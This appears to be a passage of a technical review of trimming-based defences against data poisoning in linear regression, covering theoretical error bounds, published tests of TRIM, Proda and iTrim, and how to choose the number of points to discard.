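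That added error does not disappear as the dataset grows. Shen and Sanghavi confirmed this in simulations with 100 features, where the error under heavy noise stopped falling as they added data. Suggala and colleagues note that when the attacker can see the data, no method can guarantee a prediction error below the order of the poisoning rate times σ.

Shen and Sanghavi also prove more generally that, for a wide range of loss functions, the exact trimmed-loss minimiser reaches the same loss as the true model as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the true model has the lowest trimmed loss on the population, including its bad points. This assumption may be reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker can try to make it false.

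Another theorem covers data from several linear models, as when the poisoned points follow a line of their own. The trimming loop can converge to the genuine model if the defender keeps fewer points than there are genuine ones and the starting model is close enough to the genuine model. How close it must be depends on the noise and on how many points the defender keeps.

The method of Suggala and colleagues tolerates far more corruption because it assumes a weaker attacker, who chooses the false responses without seeing the data. They show that a fixed trimming rule can get stuck when there are many outliers, and they use an adaptive, partly random threshold instead. For Gaussian features, the tolerable share of false responses approaches 100% as the number of data points N grows. It does so extremely slowly, as 1 − c/log log N, where c is an unspecified constant. If c were 1, a million points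 would allow about 62%.

This does not contradict the 50% limit, because an attacker needs to know a point's features to give it the response a rival model would predict. The assumption suits click fraud or ratings fraud, which the authors mention, better than a poisoner who designs each point.

### Why false features are harder

An attacker who also controls the features can give a poisoned point high leverage. Suppose 100 genuine points all lie at (1, 1) and the model is a line through the origin. One poisoned point at (200, 0) reduces the slope from 1 to 0.002. The poisoned point then has a residual of 0.5, while every genuine point has a residual of 1.0. TRIM discards a genuine point and keeps the poisoned one, unless its random start leaves the poisoned point out, which has a 1 in 101 chance of happening. An attacker who can change only responses would need a genuine point at x = 200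 to do this.

Limiting features to the range from 0 to 1 does not remove the problem. If the genuine values are all close to 0.005, a poisoned point at 1 has the same effect.

In this example, the trimmed loss is lowest when the poison is discarded, so an exact solver would remove the poison. Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, identify a problem that remains even with unlimited computing power. A defender could try every subset of the right size and keep the one with the lowest loss. At least one subset contains only genuine points and has a low loss, but a partly poisoned subset may have an even lower loss under a model that fits the genuine data badly. They prove that no method can give a meaningful guarantee without some assumption about the distribution of the genuine data.

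The guarantees assume hypercontractivity, which means that there is a constant C such that, for every direction u, the average of (x·u)⁴ over the genuine distribution is at most C² times the square of the average of (x·u)². This prevents a few rare points from supplying most of the spread in any direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, removing a fraction α of the genuine points reduces the total of (x·u)² by at most a fraction C√α.

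This property is enough to extend Theorem 2 to the whole genuine dataset. The average of (x·δ)² over D′ was at most 4L/(1 − α). If the genuine sample is hypercontractive and C√α < 1, the average over all the genuine points is at most 4L/(1 − C√α). For ordinary least squares, the MSE of θ̂ on the genuine data equals L plus this average, so it is at most

L(1 + 4/(1 − C√α)).

For a large Gaussian sample, C is √3, and the bound is 7.5L at α = 0.05 and 18.7L at α = 0.2. These figures come from a crude argument, but they show how much the bound can grow in the step from D′ to the whole dataset. For a column of zeros and ones in which only a share q of the entries are ones, C is at least 1/√q. The argument then gives no bound once α reaches q, when the attacker has enough points to displace every genuine member of the category.

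Klivans and colleagues prove a sharper bound. If the poisoning rate ε is below a constant divided by C², the error exceeds the best achievable level by at most order √ε. They also show that no method can improve on the √ε bound under these assumptions.

Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so the algorithm solves an easier problem. It computes averages that the proof can treat as averages over many good pairs of subset and model, rather than choosing a single pair. Because the squared loss is convex, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average loss of the models in those pairs. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it requires solving a very large optimisation problem.

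### How much data a fast method needs

*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) gives more accurate polynomial-time methods for Gaussian features. According to the summary in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026), their error is of order σε log(1/ε) when an attacker falsifies both features and responses. To reach this error, the methods need about d/ε² data points when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and about d²/ε² when their covariance is unknown.

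Many real datasets are too small to meet the second figure. The warfarin dataset has 167 coded features, so d² alone is about 28,000, roughly five times the number of patients. Dividing by ε² makes the requirement much larger.

Adil and colleagues study what is possible when the number of points is closer to d than to d². The answer depends on the condition number κ, which is the largest variance of the features in any direction divided by the smallest. Their new algorithm needs about d/ε⁴ points, runs in nearly linear time on well-conditioned data, and has an error of order σ√(εκ). It works only if εκ is below some constant. Coded categories can easily make κ large. For example, if one category contains half of the patients and another contains 1%, κ is at least 25.

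They also prove that this error is close to the best possible for a broad class of efficient algorithms, those that use the data only through approximate averages. Such algorithms need about d² points to do substantially better. Another result suggests that when εκ is large, an efficient method may need many more than d points just to do much better than a model that always predicts zero.

These limits concern computation. Adil and colleagues cite a 2020 result showing that an error of order σε is achievable with only about d/ε² points, but in exponential time. A 0.02-second TRIM run is therefore unlikely to match the best possible accuracy in the worst case, even on Gaussian data.

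### Filtering the features before trimming

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, filter the data by its features alone before trimming. The filter finds the direction in which the remaining points vary most, removes points at random with a higher probability for those farther out in that direction, and repeats until no direction has too much variance. These probabilities make the filter more likely to remove poisoned points than genuine ones, and the total it removes is at most proportional to the poisoning rate.

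After filtering, no small group of points has much weight in any direction, which is close to what TORRENT's condition requires. Any remaining poisoned points have limited leverage, so they can do little more damage than points with genuine features and false responses. In the example above, the filter would tend to remove the point at x = 200 before it could pull any regression fit towards it.

Pensia and colleagues prove an error bound for the model that the trimming loop returns after this step, without assuming that it reaches the global minimum. They make several assumptions:

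- The genuine features have mean zero, uncorrelated entries of equal variance, and bounded fourth moments.
- The noise is independent of the features.
- The poisoning rate is below a small constant.
- N is at least of order d log d.
- The trimming fraction is somewhat larger than the poisoning rate.

With plenty of data, the error in the coefficients is then of order σε^(1/2 − 1/k), where ε is the poisoning rate and k is the number of bounded moments of the noise. With four bounded moments, this is σε^(1/4), which falls slowly as the poisoning rate falls; at a rate of 1%, ε^(1/4) is still 0.32. If the noise has only a finite variance, the exponent is zero, and the bound stays at the order of σ no matter how few points are poisoned.

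Huber regression has a better guarantee after the same filter, with an error of order σε^(3/4) under similar assumptions. At a poisoning rate of 1%, ε^(3/4) is about 0.03. Pensia and colleagues do not know whether trimming is less accurate or their proof is too loose. They show that one more correction step gives trimming a nearly optimal error.

The main practical difficulty is the assumption about the covariance. If the defender knows the covariance of the genuine features, a linear transformation can make them uncorrelated with equal variance. Jagielski and colleagues point out that defenders usually don't know it and that an attacker can distort an estimate made from the training data. For Huber regression, Pensia and colleagues relax the assumption to allow an unknown covariance within a factor of two of the ideal, but with a larger error, of order σ√ε. The filter may also remove genuine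 records of people with unusual features.

Later work has refined these results but still needs assumptions about the genuine features. *Robust Regression under Adversarial Contamination* (2024) studies the Welsch loss, which levels off for large residuals, and achieves the best possible dependence on the share of false responses. It adds the same kind of filter to handle false features. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) reports that Oliveira and Resende proved a slightly better bound for a trimmed estimator in 2025, but that the estimator is still very difficult to compute, even for linear regression. For least trimmed squares itself, *RobustLDS* (2026), a paper on learning dynamical systems from corrupted data, still cites the guarantees of Bhatia and colleagues and of Pensia and colleagues.

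## Tests against attacks that maximise overall error

The proofs cover either low poisoning rates or only part of the genuine data, so they do not establish how TRIM behaves at a rate of 20%, the usual upper limit in research. Jagielski and colleagues tested this in 2018 on three public datasets: the warfarin records, loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club (with interest rate as the response) and house sales (with price as the response). They took 1,400 records from each, roughly the size of the smallest dataset, and split them into equal thirds for training, validation and testing. They added poisoned points at rates from 4% to 20% and averaged the results over five runs.

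The training sets were therefore small, each with about 467 genuine points and, at the highest poisoning rate, about 117 poisoned ones. The house-price models had 276 coefficients, many of which the genuine points barely determined, so the poisoned points could distort them.

### The attacks of 2018

The team's strongest attack, OptP, is designed to cause the largest possible error and requires detailed knowledge of the learning algorithm. StatP is meant to do nearly as much damage but needs only estimates of the features' means and covariances and the ability to query the model. The team adapted an earlier attack on classifiers as a baseline.

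With LASSO on the house data and a 20% poisoning rate, the baseline attack produced an MSE of 0.054, while OptP produced an MSE of 0.369. Responses in these tests range from 0 to 1, so an MSE of 0.369 means a typical error of about 0.61, more than half the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive house. Across all the tests, the largest rise in MSE over an unpoisoned model was 156-fold. Ridge did better on the house data, but its MSE still rose 60-fold.

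The attacks did much less damage on the loan data. At the same rate, the baseline produced an MSE of 0.027 and OptP produced 0.038. A linear model fits the loan data poorly even without poison, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that poisoned points do less added harm when the genuine points are already widely scattered.

StatP was usually somewhat weaker than OptP, although it did 11% more damage to LASSO on the loan data. On the house data, StatP took about a tenth of a second, while OptP took between five and seven minutes. Neither attack needed the victim's own training set. When the team built StatP's points from substitute data, the error was between 89% and 111% of what it was when they used the victim's data. OptP's results varied more, from 48% to 178%.

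### How the defences compared

Jagielski and colleagues tested the defences against the OptP attack. The table gives the errors for ridge regression on the house data as multiples of the unpoisoned model's error.

| Defence | Error relative to the unpoisoned model | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – |
| Huber's loss | about 198 | 7.86 s |
| RONI | 71 | 15.69 s |
| RANSAC | 4.7 | 0.33 s |
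| TRIM | within 1% of the unpoisoned model | 0.02 s |

The figure for Huber's loss comes from multiplying two published ratios, and assumes that both refer to the house data.

Two of the established methods therefore did worse than no defence. Huber's loss is known to be weak against points with extreme features, and this is a more likely cause of its poor result than bad tuning alone, since the team tried five thresholds and reported the best. RONI judges points one at a time, and one poisoned point among more than a hundred changes the model very little. It also measured harm on 50 points that could include poison.

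A fifth method, which Chen, Caramanis and Mannor published in 2013, had an error up to 63,087 times that of the undefended model, so the team left it out of the charts. Its proof of robustness assumes that features are uncorrelated, which is not true of real datasets like these.

According to the paper's results section, TRIM's error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's in every case, but according to its theory section, this was true only in most cases. The exception in TRIM's favour was LASSO on the house data, where its error was 6.42% lower than the unpoisoned model's. If TRIM had discarded exactly the poisoned points and used the same penalty strength, it would have returned the unpoisoned model, so it must have kept some poisoned points in place of genuine ones or used a different penalty strength. It may have dropped a few genuine houses with odd prices and kept some fairly harmless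 poisoned points.

### How hard the test was

The team gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, which a real defender would rarely know. RANSAC had the same advantage, because the team accepted a RANSAC model only if it left out fewer points than the attacker had added. Huber's loss has no setting that uses this number.

In the 2018 experiments, the attacker had no information about the defence. OptP chooses points to damage a model that trains on all the data it receives. An attacker who expected TRIM would look for the points that do the most harm after trimming, and these could be quite different. The experiments did not include such an attack, so they measure how well TRIM handles an attacker who does not expect it.

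Jagielski and colleagues say the older methods failed because the poisoned points are inliers, meaning points that resemble the genuine data. This description only partly fits StatP. The attack starts from points with the same means and covariances as the training data, but then moves every feature to one end of its range and sets the response to 0 or 1. The values 0 and 1 are ordinary for a coded category, but a numerical feature such as floor area can then take only the smallest or largest value in the data. Five of the six best versions of OptP also began with responses at 0 or 1.

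Poisoned points with extreme responses are easier to detect for a defence based on residuals. Suppose 20% of the points in a region of the feature space are poisoned, and their responses lie a distance D from the genuine ones. A model free to fit that region predicts the average response there, 0.2D from the genuine responses and 0.8D from the poisoned ones. Genuine house prices also vary around the model's predictions, by about 0.05 if the 156-fold rise refers to LASSO on that data. With D = 0.5, the residuals are 0.1 and 0.4, so the two groups are easy to separate. With D = 0.05, the residuals are 0.01 and 0.04, and the ordinary variation hides the difference.

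An attacker who pushes responses to the edge therefore does more damage to an undefended model but makes the poison easier to find. Extreme features make it harder to find, because few genuine points may lie in the same region, and poisoned points can be the majority there even when they are a small share of the whole dataset. If they make up 60% of a region, the residuals are 0.6D for the genuine points and 0.4D for the poisoned ones, so TRIM discards genuine points. The 2018 results suggest that this seldom did much harm at poisoning rates up to 20%, but they are final errors and do not show which points TRIM kept.

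Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, also note that defences which reject extreme values can detect attacks that maximise overall error. In their small synthetic example, TRIM easily filtered out poisoned points designed only to maximise error.

### A stronger attack, and Proda

Wen and colleagues, who included one of TRIM's authors, proposed a new attack and a new defence. Their attack, Nopt, maximises the error on the genuine and poisoned points together, whereas OptP maximises the error on the genuine data only. They added a fourth dataset, on bicycle rentals, and compared the attacks under four types of linear regression. At a 20% poisoning rate, Nopt produced a larger MSE than OptP in all 16 combinations of dataset and regression type, by factors of 1.1 to 4.2.

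The MSEs reported for Nopt may exaggerate the harm it does. Wen and colleagues write at one point that Nopt raises the model's error on the training set, which contains the poisoned points. If that is the error they report, a poisoned point that the model fits badly raises the MSE even if predictions for genuine points are unaffected. For example, if a fifth of the points are poisoned and each has a residual of 0.7, they contribute 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098 to the MSE even when the model predicts every genuine point perfectly. Most of the MSEs reported for Nopt are between 0.07 and 0.16.

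Nopt's objective also increases with the residuals of the poisoned points, and trimming removes points with large residuals. An attack that scores higher on this objective could therefore be easier for TRIM to defend against.

The defence, Proda, tries to find at least one small group of points with no poison in it. It works as follows.

1. Draw many random groups of g points each.
2. Fit a regression to each group.
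3. For each fitted model, keep the n points in the full dataset that lie closest to it.
4. Refit to those n points and record the MSE.
5. Return the set of n points with the lowest MSE.

At a poisoning rate r, a random group of g points is entirely genuine with probability (1 − r)^g. The chance that all of m groups contain poison is (1 − (1 − r)^g)^m. To keep this below a chosen failure probability ε, the defender needs

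m ≥ ln ε / ln(1 − (1 − r)^g).

Wen and colleagues set ε, the accepted probability that no group is clean, to 1 in 100,000. With groups of five and a poisoning rate of 20%, a group is clean with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, and the formula gives 29 groups. At 40%, the probability falls to 0.6⁵ = 0.078 and the number rises to 143. These figures follow from the formula in the paper's text, but the version in the pseudocode is garbled, and the timing table has 28 instead of 29 because of rounding down. The formula treats the draws as independent. Drawing without replacement from a training set of 375 points raises the first figure from 29 to 30.

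Even a group of five genuine points may give a poor line, so the n points closest to it can still include poison. The set with the lowest MSE may also have started from a poisoned group. Wen and colleagues argue that any poison in this set must follow the pattern of the genuine data and so do little harm, but Klivans, Kothari and Meka showed that a partly poisoned set can have the lowest loss under a bad model.

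Proda closely resembles FAST-LTS. They differ mainly in that FAST-LTS repeats the selecting and refitting, while Proda does each once per group. Continuing with TRIM's loop from Proda's best set could lower the trimmed loss but not raise it.

### TRIM and Proda side by side

The group must have at least one more point than there are features, which makes Proda impractical for data like that in the 2018 tests. The warfarin data would again need more than 10^17 random draws. Citing computational limits, Wen and colleagues used only the first few features of each dataset in their defence tests: five for houses, four for loans, three for warfarin and eight for bicycle rentals. The clean training set had 300 points.

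Under these conditions, with LASSO and a 20% poisoning rate, TRIM had a lower error than Proda when the groups were small, except on the bicycle data, where they did equally well. Proda improved as the groups grew. With groups of 50, both defences performed well at every poisoning rate from 4% to 20%, and their results were nearly identical on three of the four datasets.

Larger groups take longer because they are much less likely to be clean. The table gives the time needed at a poisoning rate of 20%. The team calculated these times, which work out to one millisecond per group, and did not measure them. The text contradicts the tables by giving a speed a million times faster.

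| Points per group | Dataset | Groups needed | Calculated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loans | 29 | 0.03 s |
| 28 | Houses | about 5,900 | 5.9 s |
| 50 | Houses | about 807,000 | 13 minutes |
| 60 | Warfarin | about 7.5 million | 2.1 hours |

Wen and colleagues report that TRIM takes an average of 0.021 seconds on every dataset. In the 13 minutes that Proda takes for groups of 50, TRIM could run from about 38,000 different random starts. Their case for Proda depends on the claim that TRIM can take exponential time, which is wrong for any fixed number of features.

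The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. On the house data at a 20% poisoning rate, Proda's error was 0.005, against 0.03 for the model trained on clean data. On the bicycle data, Proda's error was about 10^−19, which is zero apart from rounding, against 0.015 for the clean model. Wen and colleagues suggest that Proda also removes bad points that were already in the clean data. But they say they compared the dataset each defence returns with the clean dataset, so the errors were probably measured on the points each defence kept. Both defences keep the points that fit best, so the error on those points will be low even if the model predicts new cases poorly.

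This problem affects their test of a defender who guesses the poisoning rate. When the true rate on the house data was 20% and the defender assumed 10%, Proda's error was 0.075, compared with 0.005 when the defender knew the rate. Assuming 20% when the true rate was 4% appeared to do no harm, with an error of 0.002. But discarding more of the badly fitting points always improves the score on this measure, so the result does not show that discarding too many is safe.

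Proda left almost the same error after OptP as after Nopt, which is consistent with Nopt's extra strength coming from points that are easy to remove. However, the undefended errors in that comparison are unreliable, because the figures listed for poisoning rates of 4%, 12% and 20% are the same ones another table gives for three types of regression, all at 20%.

### Later tests by other groups

The 2026 study by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent replication. They prepared the loan data as the 2018 team did and added datasets on heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use. They compared TRIM with Proda, Huber's loss and SEVER, a defence that looks for unusual gradients. Their attack can balance damage against the risk of detection. With concealment switched off, it is the same kind of attack as OptP.

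In most of these tests, TRIM, Proda and SEVER worked well at low poisoning rates and got worse as the rate rose. Even when the attacker did not try to hide the poison, some defences helped only below a rate of about 15% and did harm above it. TRIM's success at 20% in 2018 may therefore not carry over to other datasets. When the attacker tried to avoid detection, most defences did worse than having no defence.

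A synthetic example shows the change more clearly. TRIM, which was again given the exact number of poisoned points, removed them at a poisoning rate of 20% but began to miss some at about 24%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe that the poison had by then pulled the model so far that the genuine points had residuals as large as the poisoned ones. For this to happen, poisoned points need to outnumber genuine ones only in their own region, so TRIM can fail well below the theoretical limit of 50%.

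Poisoning rates above 20% may also be more realistic than the earlier papers assumed. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that training data often comes from large numbers of similar sensors made by a few suppliers. An attacker who finds a flaw in one device can compromise many others with little extra effort.

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, tested trimming in a system where a regression predicts the cost of each step in a small road grid and a second program uses those predictions to choose a route. They measured regret, the extra cost of the chosen route over the best one. They ran trimming for three rounds and set the trimming fraction to the true share of corrupted points.

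When large random errors affected 20% of the training responses, trimming was the best method tested, reducing regret from 0.960 to 0.854. A model trained on clean data had a regret of 0.826, so trimming removed almost four-fifths of the increase caused by the errors. In a second task, with 30% of the responses corrupted, it removed about nine-tenths of the increase.

The result reversed when Zhang and colleagues replaced the random errors with smaller shifts designed to change the chosen route. With 40% of the responses shifted, trimming raised regret from 0.859 to 0.898 and did worse than no defence in 84% of the runs. The shifts were small compared with the ordinary noise, so trimming discarded clean points as often as corrupted ones. Knowing the exact number of corrupted points did not help, because their residuals no longer distinguished them from clean points.

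One successful test did not give the defence the exact number of poisoned points. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026), a paper on optimisation software, includes an example of classifying images as the digit 0 or 1. Flipping 1% of the training labels reduced a standard classifier's accuracy from 99.1% to 89.3%. A trimmed version that could discard up to 5% of the images gave every flipped one a weight of zero and reached 98.4%. This is weak evidence about regression, because the flipped labels were gross errors, while a false response in regression can be only slightly wrong. Across 26 regression datasets, Müller and colleagues found that TRIM's success depends heavily on how much poison the defender assumes.

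## Choosing how many points to discard

In nearly all of these tests, TRIM received the exact number of poisoned points. Zhang and colleagues call this an "oracle choice" that favours the method. A real defender has to guess this number, and the data may contain no poison.

The defender usually guesses a poisoning ratio, a, and TRIM keeps N/(1 + a) of the N training points. Suppose an attacker adds 40 points to 1,000 genuine ones, so the true ratio is 0.04. A defender who assumes 0.02 keeps 1,019 of the 1,040 points and discards 21, which leaves at least 19 poisoned points. A defender who assumes 0.14 keeps 912 and discards 128, at least 88 of them genuine. With no attack, the same defender would discard 123 of the 1,000 genuine points.

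Müller and colleagues measured how guessing the poisoning ratio too low or too high affects TRIM. They poisoned the warfarin, loan and house data at a ratio of 0.04, ran TRIM with assumed ratios from 0 to 0.10, and tested the resulting models on separate data. The average error was lowest at the correct ratio and rose on either side of it. When the guess was too low, the remaining poison distorted the model, and when it was too high, the points TRIM kept no longer represented the test data.

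Wen and colleagues instead advise users of their defence, Proda, to assume a higher poisoning rate than any realistic attack would reach. They reason that if the data holds less poison than assumed, the points kept should still be clean. Guessing high appeared to do no harm in their tests, but they probably scored Proda on the points it kept. Müller and colleagues used separate test data, so their results are a better guide.

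### Why the training error cannot settle the number

Choosing the trimming fraction with the lowest training error would always favour discarding the most points. Given the best possible fit to any number of points, dropping the point with the largest residual never raises the average squared error of the others, and refitting the model to them cannot raise it either. At the extreme, a model with ten coefficients can usually fit ten points exactly.

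The fall can be large even when there is nothing to remove. If the residuals are purely Gaussian, discarding the largest 10% of them lowers the measured variance to about 62% of its true value. The cut falls at c = 1.645 standard deviations, and the remaining variance, as a share of the original, is

1 − 2cφ(c)/0.9 = 0.62,

where φ is the standard normal density. An assumed ratio of 0.14, which discards 12.3% of the points, lowers the variance to 57%.

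Statisticians often correct the trimmed variance by dividing it by this factor. Berenguer-Rico, Johansen and Nielsen (2021) explain in *A model where the Least Trimmed Squares estimator is maximum likelihood* that the correction depends on the distribution of the errors, which is unknown in practice, so analysts usually assume a normal one. In their model, where every discarded point is an outlier, the variance needs no correction. The defender would therefore need to know whether the discarded points were genuine before interpreting the training error.

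Machine learning practitioners normally choose such settings by holding back part of the data for validation. But if they held back a random fifth of the 1,040 points, about 8 of those 208 would be poisoned. If each poisoned point had a residual of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 8 would add 0.025 to the validation MSE, about eight times what the genuine points add if their own MSE is 0.003. A model that fits the poisoned points more closely could then get the better score. Using the median error instead would limit the influence of a few extreme points, but it would also hide large errors on a minority of genuine ones. Some defences avoid the problem by requiring a small dataset that the defender trusts.

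### Searching for a kink

In 2020, Müller and colleagues proposed iTrim, which estimates the poisoning ratio from how the training error falls.

1. Choose the largest plausible ratio and divide the range up to it into equal steps. With a maximum of 0.14 and six candidates, these are 0, 0.028, 0.056, 0.084, 0.112 and 0.14.
2. Run TRIM with each candidate ratio and record the model's error on the points kept.
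3. Find the first candidate whose training error differs from the previous one by less than a threshold.
4. Return the points that TRIM keeps at that ratio.

The threshold is 0.001 for features and responses rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method relies on a pattern the team saw in their poisoned data. In the warfarin data with a poisoning ratio of 0.04, the training error of one model fell by several orders of magnitude as the assumed ratio rose to 0.04, then barely changed. The test error was also lowest at 0.04. They interpret the point where the training error levels off as the point at which TRIM has removed all the poison.

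They tested the method on 26 public datasets of at least 1,000 points each, including the three from the 2018 TRIM study. They trained four linear and three non-linear types of regression model at poisoning ratios from 0 to 0.10. They poisoned the data with Flip, the response-flipping attack from their warfarin experiment. At a ratio of 0.04, Flip doubled the MSE of most models.

StatP, the faster attack from 2018, hardly affected the non-linear models. With 10% poison, a neural network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. StatP places its points in the corners of the feature range, where genuine points are rare, so a flexible model can fit them without changing its predictions elsewhere. Flip's points have ordinary features and extreme responses, so they conflict with genuine points that have similar features. They also tend to have large residuals, which makes Flip fairly easy for trimming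 to handle.

TRIM was given an assumed ratio of 0.14, and iTrim could search up to the same value, to imitate a defender who prefers to guess high. Both defences reduced the damage, and iTrim almost always left the lower test error. Its advantage was clearest at true ratios below 0.08 and shrank as the true ratio approached 0.14. Since the true ratio never exceeded 0.10, TRIM discarded too many points in every test. The comparison therefore shows that searching works better than a high guess, but it didn't test a well-informed guess.

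### Warfarin with a defence

The team also ran iTrim on the warfarin data with 2% poison. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted doses.

| Model | Clean data | Poisoned | Poisoned, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all seven models | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

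With iTrim, the median error returned almost to its clean value, and the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose recovered too.

Huber regression alone kept the error to 8.46, and it needs no estimate of how many points are poisoned. A hospital facing only this attack could have switched to it, but that would be risky against an attacker who also chooses extreme features, as the 2018 tests on house prices showed.

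### When the drop disappears

iTrim assumes that removing poison causes a visible drop in the training error. The size of the drop depends on how badly the poisoned points fit. Take the 1,000 genuine points again, with normally distributed residuals and an MSE of 0.003, about the clean level in the tests on 26 datasets. Let all 40 poisoned responses lie the same distance from the genuine line, and suppose for simplicity that the fitted model stays on that line. The table shows the approximate training MSE, in thousandths, so iTrim's threshold is 1.0.

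| Assumed ratio | No poison | 40 poisoned points, 0.8 from the line | 40 poisoned points, 0.15 from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.028 | 2.5 | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.056 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.084 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

When the poisoned points are at a distance of 0.8, the error falls steeply until TRIM has removed them all, as Müller and colleagues describe. At 0.15, the first step lowers the error by only 0.6, compared with 0.5 when there is no poison. iTrim stops at 0.028 in both cases, and in the poisoned case it leaves about 17 of the 40 poisoned points in the training set. Each of these does less damage than a point 0.8 away, but an attacker can add more of them. A lower threshold would not separate the two cases, because the curves have almost the same shape.

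The example also shows a flaw in the rule as printed. The rule stops at the first small change, which comes one step after the kink. With the poison at 0.8, iTrim therefore chooses 0.084 instead of 0.056 and discards at least 41 genuine points instead of 16. It can also never choose 0, because the first candidate has no earlier one to be compared with, so it discards some points even when the data are clean.

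Müller and colleagues report that thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 perform about equally well, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. With a threshold of 0.05, iTrim would stop at the first step even with the poison at 0.8, leaving 11 poisoned points in place. With a threshold of 0.0001, no candidate up to 0.14 would qualify, even with no poison.

### The genuine points that go

When TRIM discards too many points, the extra ones are the genuine points that the model predicts worst. If the errors are symmetric and the model has the right form, this mainly reduces precision. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives an extreme example in which least trimmed squares keeps only half the points in clean normal data. It then has about 7% of the efficiency of a plain average, so it would need about 14 times as much data for the same precision.

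Trimming can do more harm when the model has the wrong form. Suppose the response is exactly x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the defender fits a straight line. The line fits worst at the two ends. With an assumed ratio of 0.14 and no poison, trimming discards the points below about 0.06 and above about 0.94, which are the best evidence that the relationship is curved. The training MSE falls by 41%, but the MSE over the whole range rises by 7%, and the error at either end grows from 0.167 to 0.186.

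Trimming handles rare cases worst when no feature identifies them. If 90% of insurance claims cost 1 unit and 10% cost 10 units, and nothing in the data predicts which will be large, the best prediction is the average cost, 1.9. TRIM with an assumed ratio of 0.14 discards every large claim and predicts 1.0, so an insurer using it would set its premiums far too low.

Including the right feature helps, but may not be enough to keep a rare group of patients in the training set. Ordinary least squares can fit a separate weight for a rare gene variant, so patients who carry it may have small residuals and be kept. LASSO may set that weight to zero because there are so few carriers. If their doses are unusual, TRIM can then discard all of them, leaving no data to estimate the weight when the model is refitted. The model's predictions for later patients with the variant will be wrong in the same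 way, but the average error over all patients may hardly change.

### Later ways of choosing the number

Many statisticians still discard a fixed share of the points by default. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) describes keeping 75% of the points as a typical choice, which lets the fit withstand up to 25% outliers. On clean data, this discards a quarter of the genuine points.

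In the penalised method of Meng and colleagues, the number of points discarded depends on the data, but the defender must choose the penalty, which sets the cut-off for residuals. A cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations would remove only about 12 of 1,000 clean, normally distributed points, whereas a fixed 25% trim would remove 250. But the defender needs to know the standard deviation of the genuine residuals, and poison can inflate any estimate of it. In the example with poison at 0.8, the estimate from the undefended fit would be 0.17, when the true value is 0.055.

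Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also replace the preset number with a cut-off. They consider the number of poisoned points impossible to estimate in practice, although in their 2026 tests they set the competing defences to reject a fixed 40% of the data. Their defence, BayesClean, rejects points that lie too far from the prediction relative to the model's estimated uncertainty. They use the same cut-offs for every dataset and poisoning rate, and in the experiments reject points beyond half a standard deviation. If this means half a standard deviation on either side of the prediction, as their description suggests, about three in five normally distributed clean points would fall outside that range.

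Berenguer-Rico and colleagues estimate how many points to keep by testing whether the kept points look normally distributed. The estimated share of good points approaches the true share as the dataset grows, provided the good points' errors are normal and every outlier's error lies outside their range. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* tested this approach on the simpler problem of estimating the centre of a set of values. With 100 values, 20 of them outliers just beyond the largest good one, Huber's method was off by about half a standard deviation, while least trimmed squares with an estimated number of good points was off by 0.002.

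Discarding the estimated number of points even worked better than discarding the true number when the good values had heavier tails than a normal distribution. The test wrongly flagged some good values in the tails as outliers, and discarding them happened to reduce the error. With skewed data, such as the insurance claims, the same mistake would distort the result. An attacker can also place poisoned points within the range of the genuine errors, where the proof does not apply.

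*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) compares estimates instead of training errors. Suppose a robust method guarantees an error of at most f(b) whenever the true poisoning rate is no higher than the assumed rate b. The defender runs it at many assumed rates and chooses the lowest rate b whose estimate lies within f(b) + f(c) of the estimate at every higher rate c. For example, suppose the estimates at 20%, 10% and 5% are 1.00, 1.05 and 1.30, with guaranteed errors of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The estimates at 5% and 10% differ by 0.25, more than the 0.15 allowed, so the defender rejects 5%. The estimates at 10% and 20% differ by 0.05, less than the 0.30 allowed, so the defender chooses 10% and uses its estimate, 1.05.

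The true rate always passes this test, because its estimate and the estimates at higher rates are all within their guaranteed errors of the right answer. The chosen rate is therefore no higher than the true one, and the final error is at most three times the error the defender could guarantee if they knew the true rate. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) concludes that knowing the rate usually matters little in theory, with exceptions such as when the covariance is also unknown.

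*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* cites Jain and colleagues for this, but they leave regression as an open question. Their method needs a kind of error guarantee that TRIM lacks. The guarantees for related methods depend on the noise level and the distribution of the genuine features, so the defender would have to know both.

Jain and colleagues also show that no method can succeed when both the poisoning rate and the spread of the genuine data are unknown. In one of their two cases, every genuine value is 0 and an attacker makes 10% of the dataset equal to some other number. In the other, there is no attacker, and 10% of the genuine values equal that number while the rest are 0. The two datasets are identical but their true averages differ, so no calculation can give the right answer for both.

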